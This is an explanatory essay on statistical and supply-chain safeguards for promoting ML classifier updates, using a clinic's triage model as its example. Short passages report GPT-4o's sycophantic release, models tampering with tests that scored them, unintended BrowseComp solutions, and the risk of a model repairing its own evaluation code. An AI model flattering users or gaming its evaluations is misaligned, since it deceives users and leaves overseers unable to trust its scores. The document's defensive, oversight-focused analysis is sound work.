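The candidate scores 91% and the incumbent 90%. On 1,920 messages they are both right or both wrong, which doesn't help to decide between them. If they were equally good, each of the other 80 messages would be like a coin toss. The candidate's lead would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80}$, or about 9 messages. Its actual lead is 20:

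$$z = \frac{50 - 30}{\sqrt{50 + 30}} \approx 2.2.$$

This is McNemar's test. Two equally good classifiers would produce a lead this large in the candidate's favour only 1% to 2% of the time. An engineer who had only the two scores, and treated them as coming from separate samples, would calculate

$$z = \frac{0.91 - 0.90}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.90 \times 0.10}{2000} + \dfrac{0.91 \times 0.09}{2000}}} \approx 1.1,$$

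and would expect such a lead about 14% of the time by chance. The second calculation overstates the noise because it ignores the fact that a hard message is usually hard for both classifiers. Pairing helps most when the models rarely disagree. If they had disagreed on 300 messages and the lead were still 20, the paired $z$ would also be only about 1.2.

Pairing a new version with a reference version can greatly reduce the number of simulated studies needed to check its error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) covers updates to automated statistical analyses. In one case, the check took 11,928 simulated studies with pairing and 114,862 from scratch. The advantage was smaller when the new version added and removed positive findings at equal rates.

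The 80 disagreements can also reveal a loss in one subgroup. They are consistent with the earlier candidate, which got only 18 of the 40 Portuguese messages right, compared with the incumbent's 36. If they came from it, 18 of the 30 messages that only the incumbent got right are in Portuguese, and the candidate gained none there. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, the chance of all 18 going against the candidate would be about 1 in 260,000, so even a group of 40 messages is enough to reveal the loss. A subgroup needs at least five disagreements for the test to be useful because, as Schröder calculates, even four out of four isn't significant at the 5% level.

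A significant result shows that one model beat another, but not necessarily that a change to the pipeline helped. Schröder retrained several models on identical data with new random seeds. In one pair, the first model alone got 87 items right and the second alone got 57. That difference would pass the test ($p = 0.008$), even though the models differed only in their random seeds. The clinic can still promote the better of two such classifiers, but if its engineers want to know whether a new training method is better, they need several runs of each method.

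### Showing that a candidate is not worse

Most weekly candidates only need to be about as good as the incumbent, so the clinic can use a non-inferiority test instead. It sets a non-inferiority margin $m$, the largest loss it will tolerate, and promotes the candidate only if the data rule out a larger one. If $b$ is the number of messages that only the candidate gets right, $c$ the number that only the incumbent gets right and $n$ the total, the candidate passes when

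$$\frac{b-c}{n} - 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} > -m.$$

With 80 disagreements, the subtracted term is about 0.74 points. A margin of 1.5 points therefore lets the candidate trail by up to 15 messages, and a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes about 95% of the time. With a margin of 0.5 points, the candidate would have to lead by at least 5 messages, and an equally good one would pass only about 30% of the time. To raise that pass rate to 80% with the same margin, the clinic would need about 9,900 labelled messages.

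A common mistake is to accept a candidate because the test found no significant difference. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a rule of this kind from China's medical device regulator, the NMPA. If retraining on new data produces no statistically significant change in performance since the last registration, the manufacturer can treat it as a minor change, with no new submission. Measuring from the last registration is sensible because it keeps a series of small losses from going unnoticed. But the smaller the test, the harder it is to find a significant difference. With separate samples of 400 patients each, a fall from 90% to 86.5% wouldn't be statistically significant. A non-inferiority test requires the manufacturer to show that the new model isn't worse by more than a set margin, so a manufacturer with too little data fails it.

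### How errors add up over many releases

Suppose that each test for improvement has a 5% false-pass rate and that none of a year's 52 candidates is better than the incumbent. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

On average, 2.6 of them would pass. This does little harm if those candidates are as good as the incumbent, but some may be slightly worse. The weeks aren't fully independent, so false promotions may come in clusters.

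The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests. Each candidate then needs a $z$ of about 3.1. With 80 disagreements, it would have to win 54 of them, a gain of 1.4 points instead of the 0.8 that a single test requires. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a more flexible method called TRUST in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. It allots part of a total error budget to each round and accepts a candidate as soon as the evidence is strong enough for that round's share. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, or the round has no budget, the incumbent stays.

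Non-inferiority rules can fail more gradually. If each release is allowed to be 0.5 points worse than its predecessor, a classifier that starts the year at 90% could fall to 64% after 52 releases without breaking the rule. The clinic's 1.5-point margin would in theory permit an even larger loss. In practice, a candidate that is truly 0.5 points worse would pass about 70% of the time, so if every candidate were that much worse than the current incumbent, the classifier would lose about 18 points in a year. Such a steady decline is plausible if, for example, the nurses' labels slowly get worse.

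The comparison with the January classifier limits the total loss of accuracy. Once the incumbent has fallen 2 points below January's accuracy, a further candidate that is no better has at most about a 5% chance of passing each week, so the limit is not absolute, but it is far tighter than 26 points. The comparison doesn't protect improvements made after January. If the classifier reached 95% in June, the rule would let it drift back down to 88%.

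### The bio-creep study

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this kind of drift in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Drug researchers call it bio-creep when each new drug is shown to be not much worse than the last and the standard of treatment slowly declines. Feng and colleagues argue the risk is greater for software because developers can change it so easily.

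In the simulations, a developer keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic classifier. A proposal is acceptable relative to an earlier model if its sensitivity or specificity is higher and neither is more than 5 points lower. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to any previously approved model. The table gives results for two scenarios, each run 50 times. It reports bad approvals as the highest average number in any window of 15 time steps.

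| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved models, under an error budget | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
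| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

In the steady decline, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. Each step was acceptable by itself, but after two steps the model was worse on both measures. Comparing each proposal only with the last approved model did not reveal this, and sensitivity ended about 7 points below where it started.

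Comparing with the original model failed in the other scenario, in which proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By the time they began to get worse, they were so much better than the original that almost any proposal passed. A comparison with a fixed reference therefore doesn't replace the comparison with the incumbent. Even with both comparisons, which the clinic uses, an improved classifier could still lose its gains in small steps.

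The error-budget policies fix this by comparing each proposal with every approved model, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. The false-pass rates of all tests within a window may add up to no more than 20%. Under the last policy in the table, the developer gets more budget by showing that a model is better than the best one so far. The clinic could similarly add a second reference whenever a classifier is shown to be a real improvement.

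These policies were slower to approve good models. In the scenario most like the clinic's, where the developer retrains the same kind of model on a growing dataset, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But the average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% with the policy of approving everything and 82.5% with the first error-budget policy. Strict testing is a poor choice for a new system that improves quickly and whose errors do little harm.

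The strict policies also failed when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the models kept shifting. In that scenario, final sensitivity was 63.3% with the first error-budget policy and 77.3% with the original model left in place. Feng and colleagues designed several scenarios to be difficult, so these numbers don't estimate how often real devices get worse. They also say that their error-budget policies can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, might solve this.

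### Changing the reference

Later work addresses both changing data and outdated references. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error guarantees assume all the data come from the same distribution, and studies approval policies for data that shift. *Certifying Model Upgrades* lists three ways to stop tolerated losses from adding up: comparing every release with a fixed reference, keeping a running budget of losses, or setting a target for the whole sequence of releases. Its experiments cover only a single upgrade, so they don't show which works best.

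A fixed reference eventually has to be replaced, because after a few years the January classifier may be so bad at current messages that matching it proves little. Lonkar proposes a bridge test, in which the new reference must show that it isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The permitted losses still add up, but more slowly. If the clinic changed its reference every six months and allowed a 1-point loss each time, it could lose 6 points over three years, plus the usual 2-point margin. This is much less than the 26 points a year that a chain of weekly comparisons could permit, and the clinic would know the total loss it was allowing.

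### A four-check gate and a looser one

Schröder's November 2026 preprint gives unusually specific thresholds for a release gate. A candidate must pass four checks, all on material it was not trained on:

- It must beat the current champion (Schröder's term for the incumbent) in a paired test at the 5% level, with related tasks counted together as one.
- It may lose at most 5 points on the test set of any earlier release.
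- It may lose at most 2 points on a frozen set of general tasks.
- The server must report the candidate's digest, and the served model must give the same answers as the trained one on at least 75% of up to eight tasks.

Schröder doesn't say explicitly which model's score the two permitted losses are measured from. Other passages suggest it is the current champion's, and there seems to be no limit on the total loss. If so, scores could fall over ten releases by 20 points on general tasks and by up to 50 on an old test set. Measuring from a score stored at each earlier release would limit the loss on that release's test set to 5 points.

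The size of the test set also changes how many lost answers a threshold allows. On a set of 40 general questions, one lost answer lowers the score by 2.5 points, so a 2-point limit allows no net loss. On a set of 200, the same limit allows a net loss of four answers per release.

The preprint's main experiments used a looser gate, which accepted any candidate with a positive net gain on a development set. It accepted all 12 candidates, and Schröder says it "filtered nothing". Three of the 12 gains weren't significant at the level set for their round. One of these three candidates won 25 items and lost 19 on the development set, which could easily be luck, but it won 99 and lost 55 on the separate exam. A gate that required significance would have blocked this real improvement because the development set was too small.

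The opposite mistake occurred in another experiment, where a larger model was promoted twice on small average gains in tests of software and engineering tasks. The first decision used a score for the original model from an older version of the serving software, which had cut off some of the model's attempts. When the original model was given the same tests on the newer version, neither promoted model showed a measurable gain over it. A promotion rule should therefore require the pipeline to rerun both models under the same conditions instead of reusing a score from months ago.

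### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) says the update did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to approve the release measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

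No threshold on the existing checks would have solved the problem, because none of them measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also less independent of the model's training than it looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could easily score well on a test of whether users liked it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence from a different kind of source.

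OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. Informal evidence could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. OpenAI also planned to add evaluations for sycophancy and let some users volunteer to test updates early. These details come from the company's own account of what went wrong and what it would change, in which it didn't specify how many testers must object to stop a release.

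### Whether people may override the rule

After the GPT-4o release, it is easy to agree that people should be able to block a candidate that passes every check. It is harder to decide whether they should also be able to promote one that fails a check.

The argument for allowing the release of a candidate that fails the rule is that rules block some good models as well as passing some bad ones. The clinic's floor alone blocks about 38% of candidates with a true rate of 93%. A scoring bug may also cause a failed check. If the incumbent is doing harm, waiting for a candidate that passes could be worse than releasing one that narrowly fails.

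Upward overrides can, however, destroy the clinic's safety argument. Suppose its managers promote one in ten of the candidates that fail, and their choices have nothing to do with true quality. The chance of releasing a classifier right at the 90% limit rises from 3.6% to

$$0.036 + 0.964 \times 0.10 \approx 13\%,$$

more than three times what the argument permits. Managers with good judgement would do better than that, but the clinic would need evidence of their judgement, and pressure to release an update usually pushes one way. Blocking can only lower the chance of a bad release.

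For routine updates, then, it seems better to let people block a model but not promote one. If the engineers suspect a scoring bug, they can fix it and run the corrected test on both models. If the incumbent is doing harm, they can restore an earlier version or have nurses read every message. If a candidate is blocked by bad luck, another can follow a week later.

Blocking has drawbacks too. An old classifier may miss urgent messages that its replacement would catch, and a manager could use the power to delay a candidate for reasons unrelated to safety. The clinic should therefore record who blocked each candidate and why, and check later whether the blocked candidates were worse. If testers keep raising the same objection, the engineers can turn it into a measured check.

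The block-only rule is hardest to defend when a service can't be switched off and all its earlier versions have the same dangerous fault. The operator may then need to release a repair that fails some other check. The operator can prepare by writing a narrow exception that states which checks a repair may fail, who must approve the repair and how soon the exception expires.

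## Making the release gate hard to change or bypass

The clinic's promotion rule is a file, and one line requires a candidate to flag at least 371 of the 400 urgent gold messages. Anyone who can edit the file can lower that threshold to 365. An engineer could also retrain the classifier after it passed, or attach last week's test results to this week's candidate. Someone with no bad intentions might do any of these things to meet a deadline. The gate therefore needs protection from the people and programs whose work it checks.

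### What "immutable" can mean

Engineers call a release process immutable when some part of it can't change, but they don't always mean the same part:

- **Released files.** The classifier released on 8 March keeps exactly the same contents for good, and any correction gets a new version number.
- **The policy during a release.** The software can't test a candidate under one version of the rule and release it under another.
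- **The gate's code.** The people and programs that produce candidates can't edit it, though somebody else can.
- **The log.** Anyone with permission can add an entry, but nobody can alter or delete one.

GitHub, where many developers publish software, lets them make releases immutable. After publication, nobody can add, change or delete the files in such a release, or move its tag, the version name that points to a particular state of the code (GitHub, *Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025). Releases from before the developer turned the setting on stay changeable unless the developer republishes them. An owner can still delete a whole release, although nobody can then reuse its tag name (GitHub, *Immutable releases*). The clinic compares every candidate with its January classifier, so it should keep a second copy of that classifier elsewhere.

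In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that software projects run in their pipelines. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* explains that whoever controls a project can point an existing tag at different code. The attackers exploited this, so a pipeline that requested the scanner by its version tag could receive their code. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, anyone who may have run a compromised version should treat every secret in the affected pipelines as exposed. In a release pipeline, those secrets could include the key that signs test results. Both sources recommend requesting code by its full digest, which nobody can point at something else.

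An append-only log usually relies on digests too. In a simple design, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later digest. Anyone who kept a copy of a recent digest can then detect the change. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of a tool for signing models, describes a signature log that users can check for their model's signature. Such a log can still contain false statements or be incomplete. If engineers tested five candidates and logged only the best, the log would pass every integrity check. The clinic's scoring program should therefore write its entry before it returns a score.

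### One release of the clinic's classifier

For example, a pipeline might train a classifier and save it as three files: the parameters, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to read. Software then computes a digest of each file. With SHA-256, a common method, every digest is 256 bits long regardless of file size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

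The software then lists the files with their digests and signs the list. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. Signing the files together is useful because combining this week's parameters with last month's tokenizer could produce nonsense, even if both files are genuine.

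The signature shows that the holder of a certain key vouched for these files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show how the classifier was made or how well it works. For that, the clinic needs attestations, which are signed statements about a file. The in-toto framework provides a general format for them, and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard specifies what an attestation about a software build has to contain. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to model training. Its list of what to record includes the data and how it was sampled, the training code, the software versions, the settings, the hardware and a digest of the training log.

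The clinic's release might produce these statements:

| Statement | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The training platform | The digest of the classifier; the digests of the training data, the code and the base model; the seed; the start and end times |
| Gold-set test | The scoring program | The digest of the classifier; the versions of the gold set and the scoring code; "374 of 400 urgent messages flagged" |
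| Release decision | The gate | The digest of the classifier; the version of the policy; the digests of the statements the gate relied on |

All of them name the same classifier by its digest, so nobody can pass off the test result as belonging to another one.

The value of a build statement depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's *Build* track defines levels of protection. At Level 1, the statement exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform also stops runs from affecting one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. The clinic should aim for Level 3, because a training job runs whatever code the engineers, or a coding model, have written. With weaker protection, that code might be able to read the key and sign a false statement about its own run.

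Even Level 3 covers only a single build. SLSA doesn't require the build's dependencies to reach the same level, because then nobody could make progress until all their suppliers had. The clinic's classifier could therefore have an excellent provenance record and still come from a base model with no record. The list of dependencies is also only best-effort, so it may be incomplete. The training data's digest can confirm which data was used, but not whether the labels are correct.

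The clinic still has to prevent people from bypassing the gate. The server could recompute the digests and check the release decision before it loads a classifier, but an engineer with control of the server could switch off that check. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a stronger arrangement on the company's own computing clusters. The cluster software checks each new job against a policy, even if the employee who submitted it had permission to do so, before issuing the certificate that the job uses to identify itself to other services. The clinic could similarly have its message database deny access to any classifier without a valid release decision, so that an unapproved classifier copied onto the server would receive no messages.

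### When an old result can support a new release

Repeating every check for a small change, such as a corrected typo in the notice that nurses receive with each version, would waste computing time and perhaps a clinician's afternoon. Pipelines therefore reuse earlier results, but those results may no longer describe the version being released.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, an October preprint by two independent researchers, define when reuse is safe. In their terms, each check is a control, and each result is an evidence record. The policy has a contract for every control, which lists the files the control depends on, how long its results last and who may sign them. An evidence record is valid for a candidate only if it meets six conditions:

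1. Somebody whom the policy authorises to run this control signed the record. The clinic's scoring program may sign a gold-set result, but the engineers who train the classifier may not.
2. The control's contract is the same now as when the control ran.
3. The deployment context is the same. A pass for sorting messages doesn't count for a classifier that sends patients advice.
4. The record covers exactly the dependencies that the contract lists, and the digest of each one matches the candidate's. Last week's gold-set result fails here, because it names last week's classifier.
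5. The record has not expired.
6. The result is a pass.

The gate releases the candidate if it was built under the current policy and has a valid record for every mandatory control. Riskier systems have more mandatory controls, which gives a team a reason to describe its system as low-risk. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore make risk classification a mandatory control too. If the team claims a lower tier, the context no longer matches the one on the classification record.

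Reuse should lead to the same decision as repeating every control. Let $D_P(k)$ be the dependencies that policy $P$ lists for control $k$, and $D^*(k)$ everything that can really change the control's result. The most important requirement is

$$D^*(k) \subseteq D_P(k),$$

which means that nothing relevant is missing from the list. The listed items also need digests or an agreed test of equivalence. The control must give the same decision whenever its inputs are the same, unless both approaches apply the same statistical rule, and the gate must work as specified.

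A control without a valid record runs under both approaches. If a control has a valid record, matching digests show that nothing on its list has changed, and a complete list means that nothing else could have changed the result. The proof fails if the list is incomplete. Suppose the clinic's subgroup check reads a small file that defines which messages count as Portuguese, and the contract doesn't mention that file. If somebody edits the definition, the old subgroup result will still meet all six conditions.

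### Separating the planner from the gate

A software component, which Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call the planner, chooses which controls to repeat. It compares the candidate with the previous version and selects every control that depends on a changed file, along with any mandatory control that has no valid record. If a file that no control lists has changed, the planner runs all the mandatory controls. The gate determines from the policy which controls are mandatory and then examines the records, without using the planner's output.

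Suppose a bug makes the planner skip the gold-set test on 8 March. The gate finds only the result from 1 March, whose digest belongs to another classifier, and blocks the release. A planner fault can cause unnecessary work or a delay, but it can't make the gate accept a candidate that lacks a valid record, because the gate's rule refers only to the candidate, the policy and the records. The clinic could therefore use fairly untrustworthy software for the planning, even a language model, and spend its review time on the much smaller gate. This depends on a correct gate, secure signing keys, and programs that accurately report what they measured.

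Many pipelines simply promote a model when all the scheduled jobs succeed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared a gate of this kind, which trusts the planner, with their full gate and with one that only verifies signatures. The signature-only gate requires a signed pass for every mandatory control and the current policy, but doesn't check who signed a pass or which version of the model it describes. They tried nine manipulations and faults on each gate:

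| Manipulation or fault | Planner-trusting | Signature-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a check that the change made necessary | released | released | blocked |
| A team reuses evidence from a different deployment | released | released | blocked |
| Someone edits a failed result into a pass after signing | released | blocked | blocked |
| The model team signs its own pass | released | released | blocked |
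| The evidence has expired | blocked | released | blocked |
| The policy changes before release | released | blocked | blocked |
| A team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | released | released | blocked |
| A mandatory check never ran | released | blocked | blocked |
| A dependency missing from the list changes | released | released | released |
| **Blocked** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

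All three gates released two legitimate candidates and blocked one that had genuinely failed a check. The gate that relied on the planner blocked the candidate with expired evidence only because the planner repeated the check, which then failed.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote the scenarios themselves, and most of them break a condition that their gate was built to check, so these counts aren't detection rates, and 8 of 9 mainly shows that the code works as designed. The failures of the simpler gates are more informative, because a team could easily believe that passing tests or valid signatures were enough. Speed doesn't justify a weaker gate, since the full check with nine controls nearly always took less than half a millisecond.

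### How often the lists are incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how often dependencies are missing from real lists in public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC). Developers list the dependencies of each stage, such as training or evaluation, in a file. DVC repeats a stage only if something on its list has changed or an earlier stage has to run again. The researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 pipelines, without running the code. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would repeat and compared them with a list of dependencies that software had derived from the code.

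DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the stage runs, but in 3.3% of commits it reused at least one result after the code or configuration behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

Reused results were out of date most often in evaluation stages (4.9%), compared with 2.8% in training and 2.0% in data preparation. This matters because release decisions depend most directly on evaluation results.

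Incomplete lists were common. Of the stages that ran a Python program, 54% left out at least one of the project's own code files. Usually this did no harm, because the missing file seldom changed unless a listed one changed too. Software can find imported code automatically, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested what would happen if it did:

| What triggers a repeat | Stage runs repeated | Commits with an out-of-date result | The same, if every environment change counts |
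|---|---|---|---|
| Listed dependencies | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Listed dependencies and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus changes to the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Listed dependencies; any unlisted change repeats everything | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code removes most of the problem for less than two percentage points of extra work. The environment is harder to handle, because a new version of a software library might change every result or none, and nobody can tell which from the code alone. The last column shows the worst case, in which every such change affects the results. Repeating the affected stages after each one seems worth the extra work when a release decision depends on the evidence.

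An out-of-date result can still be correct. The researchers examined a random sample of 40 flagged commits by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36. In 14 of these, the change had plausibly altered the result. In one case, someone had rewritten the standing instructions given to AI agents under test. In the other 22, the change was harmless, such as an unused constant. The remaining four flags were mistakes by the analysis software. If the same proportion holds for all flagged commits, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably no longer right, though the sample is small and the figure could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.7%.

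Running the code would be better evidence than reading it, but this mostly failed. The researchers selected 40 flagged events that looked suitable and tried to run each stage twice before the change and once after it. Only three stages completed all the runs with matching results before the change. One of the three gave a different result after the change. Its pipeline predicted which customers would leave, and somebody had added 13 fields to a settings file that the data stage used but didn't list. The other two gave the same result. A fourth stage ran before the change but crashed after it, so reusing its earlier pass would have meant approving code that no longer worked. Four more gave different results when the same code was run twice, and the other 32 couldn't be run properly, often because a file or a software package was missing.

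The share of harmful cases therefore depends almost entirely on how the researchers interpreted 40 commits. Public DVC projects also include coursework and hobby projects, and most commits aren't releases. The lists in a company's pipelines could be more complete than those in public projects, or less complete.

### The Cook County valuation pipeline

One of the 714 pipelines belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses it to produce initial assessed values for homes and publishes the code. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file listed the data and settings for each stage but not the scripts that ran it.

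On 24 January 2024, somebody corrected a line of the evaluation script that was meant to keep zero and negative values out of the statistics by raising them to 1. The line used `pmin`, which takes the smaller of two numbers, so it would have turned an estimate of $250,000 into 1. The correction replaced `pmin` with `pmax`, which takes the larger. The affected statistics measure whether the office values similar homes consistently and whether it treats cheap and expensive homes alike. Because the script wasn't on the list, DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction, and a gate that checked every signature and every listed digest would have accepted them.

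The replay found out-of-date results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, and the evaluation stage was affected 50 times. The maintainers then added the scripts to the lists, and the replay found no out-of-date results in the next 141 commits. The maintainers' fix supports the analysis, since they closed the same gap on their own two years before the study. The replay doesn't show that the office ever relied on outdated statistics, because it calculates what DVC would have done, and the staff may have forced a complete run.

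### Spot checks on reused results

A team that doubts its lists can repeat a random sample of the reused checks and compare the new results with the stored ones. If it repeats each reused check with probability $r$, and a missing dependency affects $n$ releases, the chance that no spot check catches the fault is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

With $r = 10\%$ and $n = 20$, this is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. At one release per week, 20 releases take almost five months. On average the fault would affect ten releases before a spot check caught it, and by then patients may have been relying on a bad classifier for weeks.

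The formula also assumes that repeating an affected check always exposes the fault. Suppose the new result has only a 35% chance of differing from the stored one, the share of plausibly harmful changes in the manual audit. The chance of missing the fault over 20 releases then rises to $(1 - 0.1 \times 0.35)^{20}$, or about 49%.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated spot checks on the real histories. Even when every repeated check exposed its fault, a 10% sample reduced the number of affected commits by only 22% if developers added each missing dependency as they found it, because new files kept introducing more missing dependencies. The reduction was 55% if developers responded to the first discovery by listing all imported code automatically, and 87% if they listed it from the start. A team that finds one missing dependency should therefore assume that there are others.

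### Models that work on their own evaluation code

Developers now use language models for some repairs to evaluation code. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure evaluating that same model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how it is measured. It also expects that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

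Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thinks its current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of any. But evidence gathered through the repaired infrastructure can't show that the repairs were made honestly. Models have in some cases tampered with the tests that scored them.

A repair made in good faith can do the same damage. Suppose the clinic's scoring code crashes whenever a classifier times out, and an engineer asks a coding model to fix it. The model makes the code skip any message on which the classifier times out. Every job now succeeds, so a busy engineer might not look any further, but the earlier candidate that flagged 345 of 400 urgent messages now scores 96% instead of 86%.

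Anthropic divides the work among people. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model's dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a separate team reviewed and criticised it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safeguards the model required. This makes it harder for one team to approve its own work, but a reviewer who starts from a report can miss a fault in the code that produced its numbers. Anthropic also used outside testers and consulted external experts on the final results, but made the decision itself. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who credits Anthropic for the disclosure but wants independent evaluators "with real authority".

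At the clinic, a coding model could be allowed to propose a change to the evaluation code but not to install it or access the signing keys. Someone other than the engineer who requested the change would review it. The software would then run the dummy models with known scores, including the one that times out on 40 messages. The coding model mustn't be able to edit those tests, or it could make a failing test pass by changing the expected score. Every test that uses the scoring code should also list it as a dependency, so that any repair invalidates the old results and the pipeline has to score both the candidate and the incumbent again.

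Reviewing every change to the code in a training pipeline would be tedious. Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit a few cases, including iterative machine-learning development, and that it uses other controls there. The clinic could let engineers and models experiment freely with training code, as long as it reviews every change to the code that scores and releases the results. There is much less of that code, and it shouldn't change often.

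### Correcting a gate that is wrong

One objection to an unchangeable gate is that mistakes in it can't be corrected. Suppose one of the 60 messages on the clinic's emergency list is a patient's joke about the hospital food giving him a heart attack. The rule requires candidates to flag all 60, so a classifier that correctly leaves the joke unflagged fails. The gate could reject a better classifier every week because of that message, while the nurses keep using an increasingly outdated one.

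The clinic can avoid this by making each published version of the policy uneditable and allowing new versions. Clinicians would publish version 8 with the joke removed and the reason recorded, and version 7 would stay in the log. A candidate built under version 7 would have to go through the gate again. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's design, it wouldn't have to repeat every check, because each record depends on its own control's contract rather than the whole policy. Correcting the emergency list would invalidate the emergency results but leave the gold-set result valid.

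A new policy can also affect the classifier already in use. If version 8 fixed a bug that had let bad classifiers through, the current one might be among them. Google's software checks running jobs against the latest version of their policies at least once a day and notifies the owners of any jobs that no longer comply. The clinic could recheck its classifier in the same way whenever its policy changes.

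The people who want a candidate released shouldn't be able to approve a new policy on their own. Google treats a change to a service's policy as a code change and reviews it. The clinic's engineers could propose version 8, but a senior clinician and somebody outside the training team would have to approve it. If a small clinic has nobody suitable, it could ask an engineer at another clinic. Nirujan and colleagues found that published designs rarely connect technical evidence with the people accountable for it, so the log should name the approvers as well as the files.

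Corrections to results also belong in the log. The public list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes an example. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 74.72% to 74.01%, because a better check for cheating had found nine more problems that the model solved in an unintended way. Anthropic published both scores and the reason for the change. It also disclosed that it had marked those answers wrong instead of repeating the test, and had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup.

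Emergencies need a faster procedure. Google lets developers override its deployment check during an outage, or if the check itself breaks. The developer has to give a reason, which the software logs with a reference to the exact code. The software also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The clinic could use a similar procedure for the narrow exception in its promotion rule, which covers urgent repairs that fail some other check. The log entry would give the classifier's digest, the failed checks, the approvers and an expiry date.

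Returning to an earlier classifier shouldn't normally require an emergency override. But if that classifier's test results have expired, or the policy has changed since its release, a strict gate will block it when the nurses need it. The clinic should therefore keep the evidence for at least one fallback version up to date. It should also count its overrides. If staff use the emergency procedure every month, most of the protection described here is gone, and someone should find out which part of the normal gate they are avoiding.

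## When the judge comes from the same process as the model

A well-protected gate accepts a test result only if it is signed, up to date and tied to the right classifier, but these checks can't detect mistakes made by both the classifier and the program that produced the result. This is a risk for the clinic because its language model supplies some of the training labels, scores some of the additional tests and shares an ancestor with the classifier.

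### How a process comes to judge itself

The simplest reason a model and its judge might make the same mistakes is that both started from the same base model. Suppose that base model saw hardly any text about a blood thinner that local patients know by a brand name. The classifier may then treat a nosebleed in a patient taking it as routine, and the judge may agree, because neither has learned that the drug makes bleeding more dangerous.

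Labels can have this effect even when the judge and the model have no common ancestor. If the language model labels the nosebleed messages "not urgent", the classifier learns to give that answer, and the language model later marks it correct. Large developers face a version of this problem. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and worries that flaws in the earlier models will be hard to fix in their successors.

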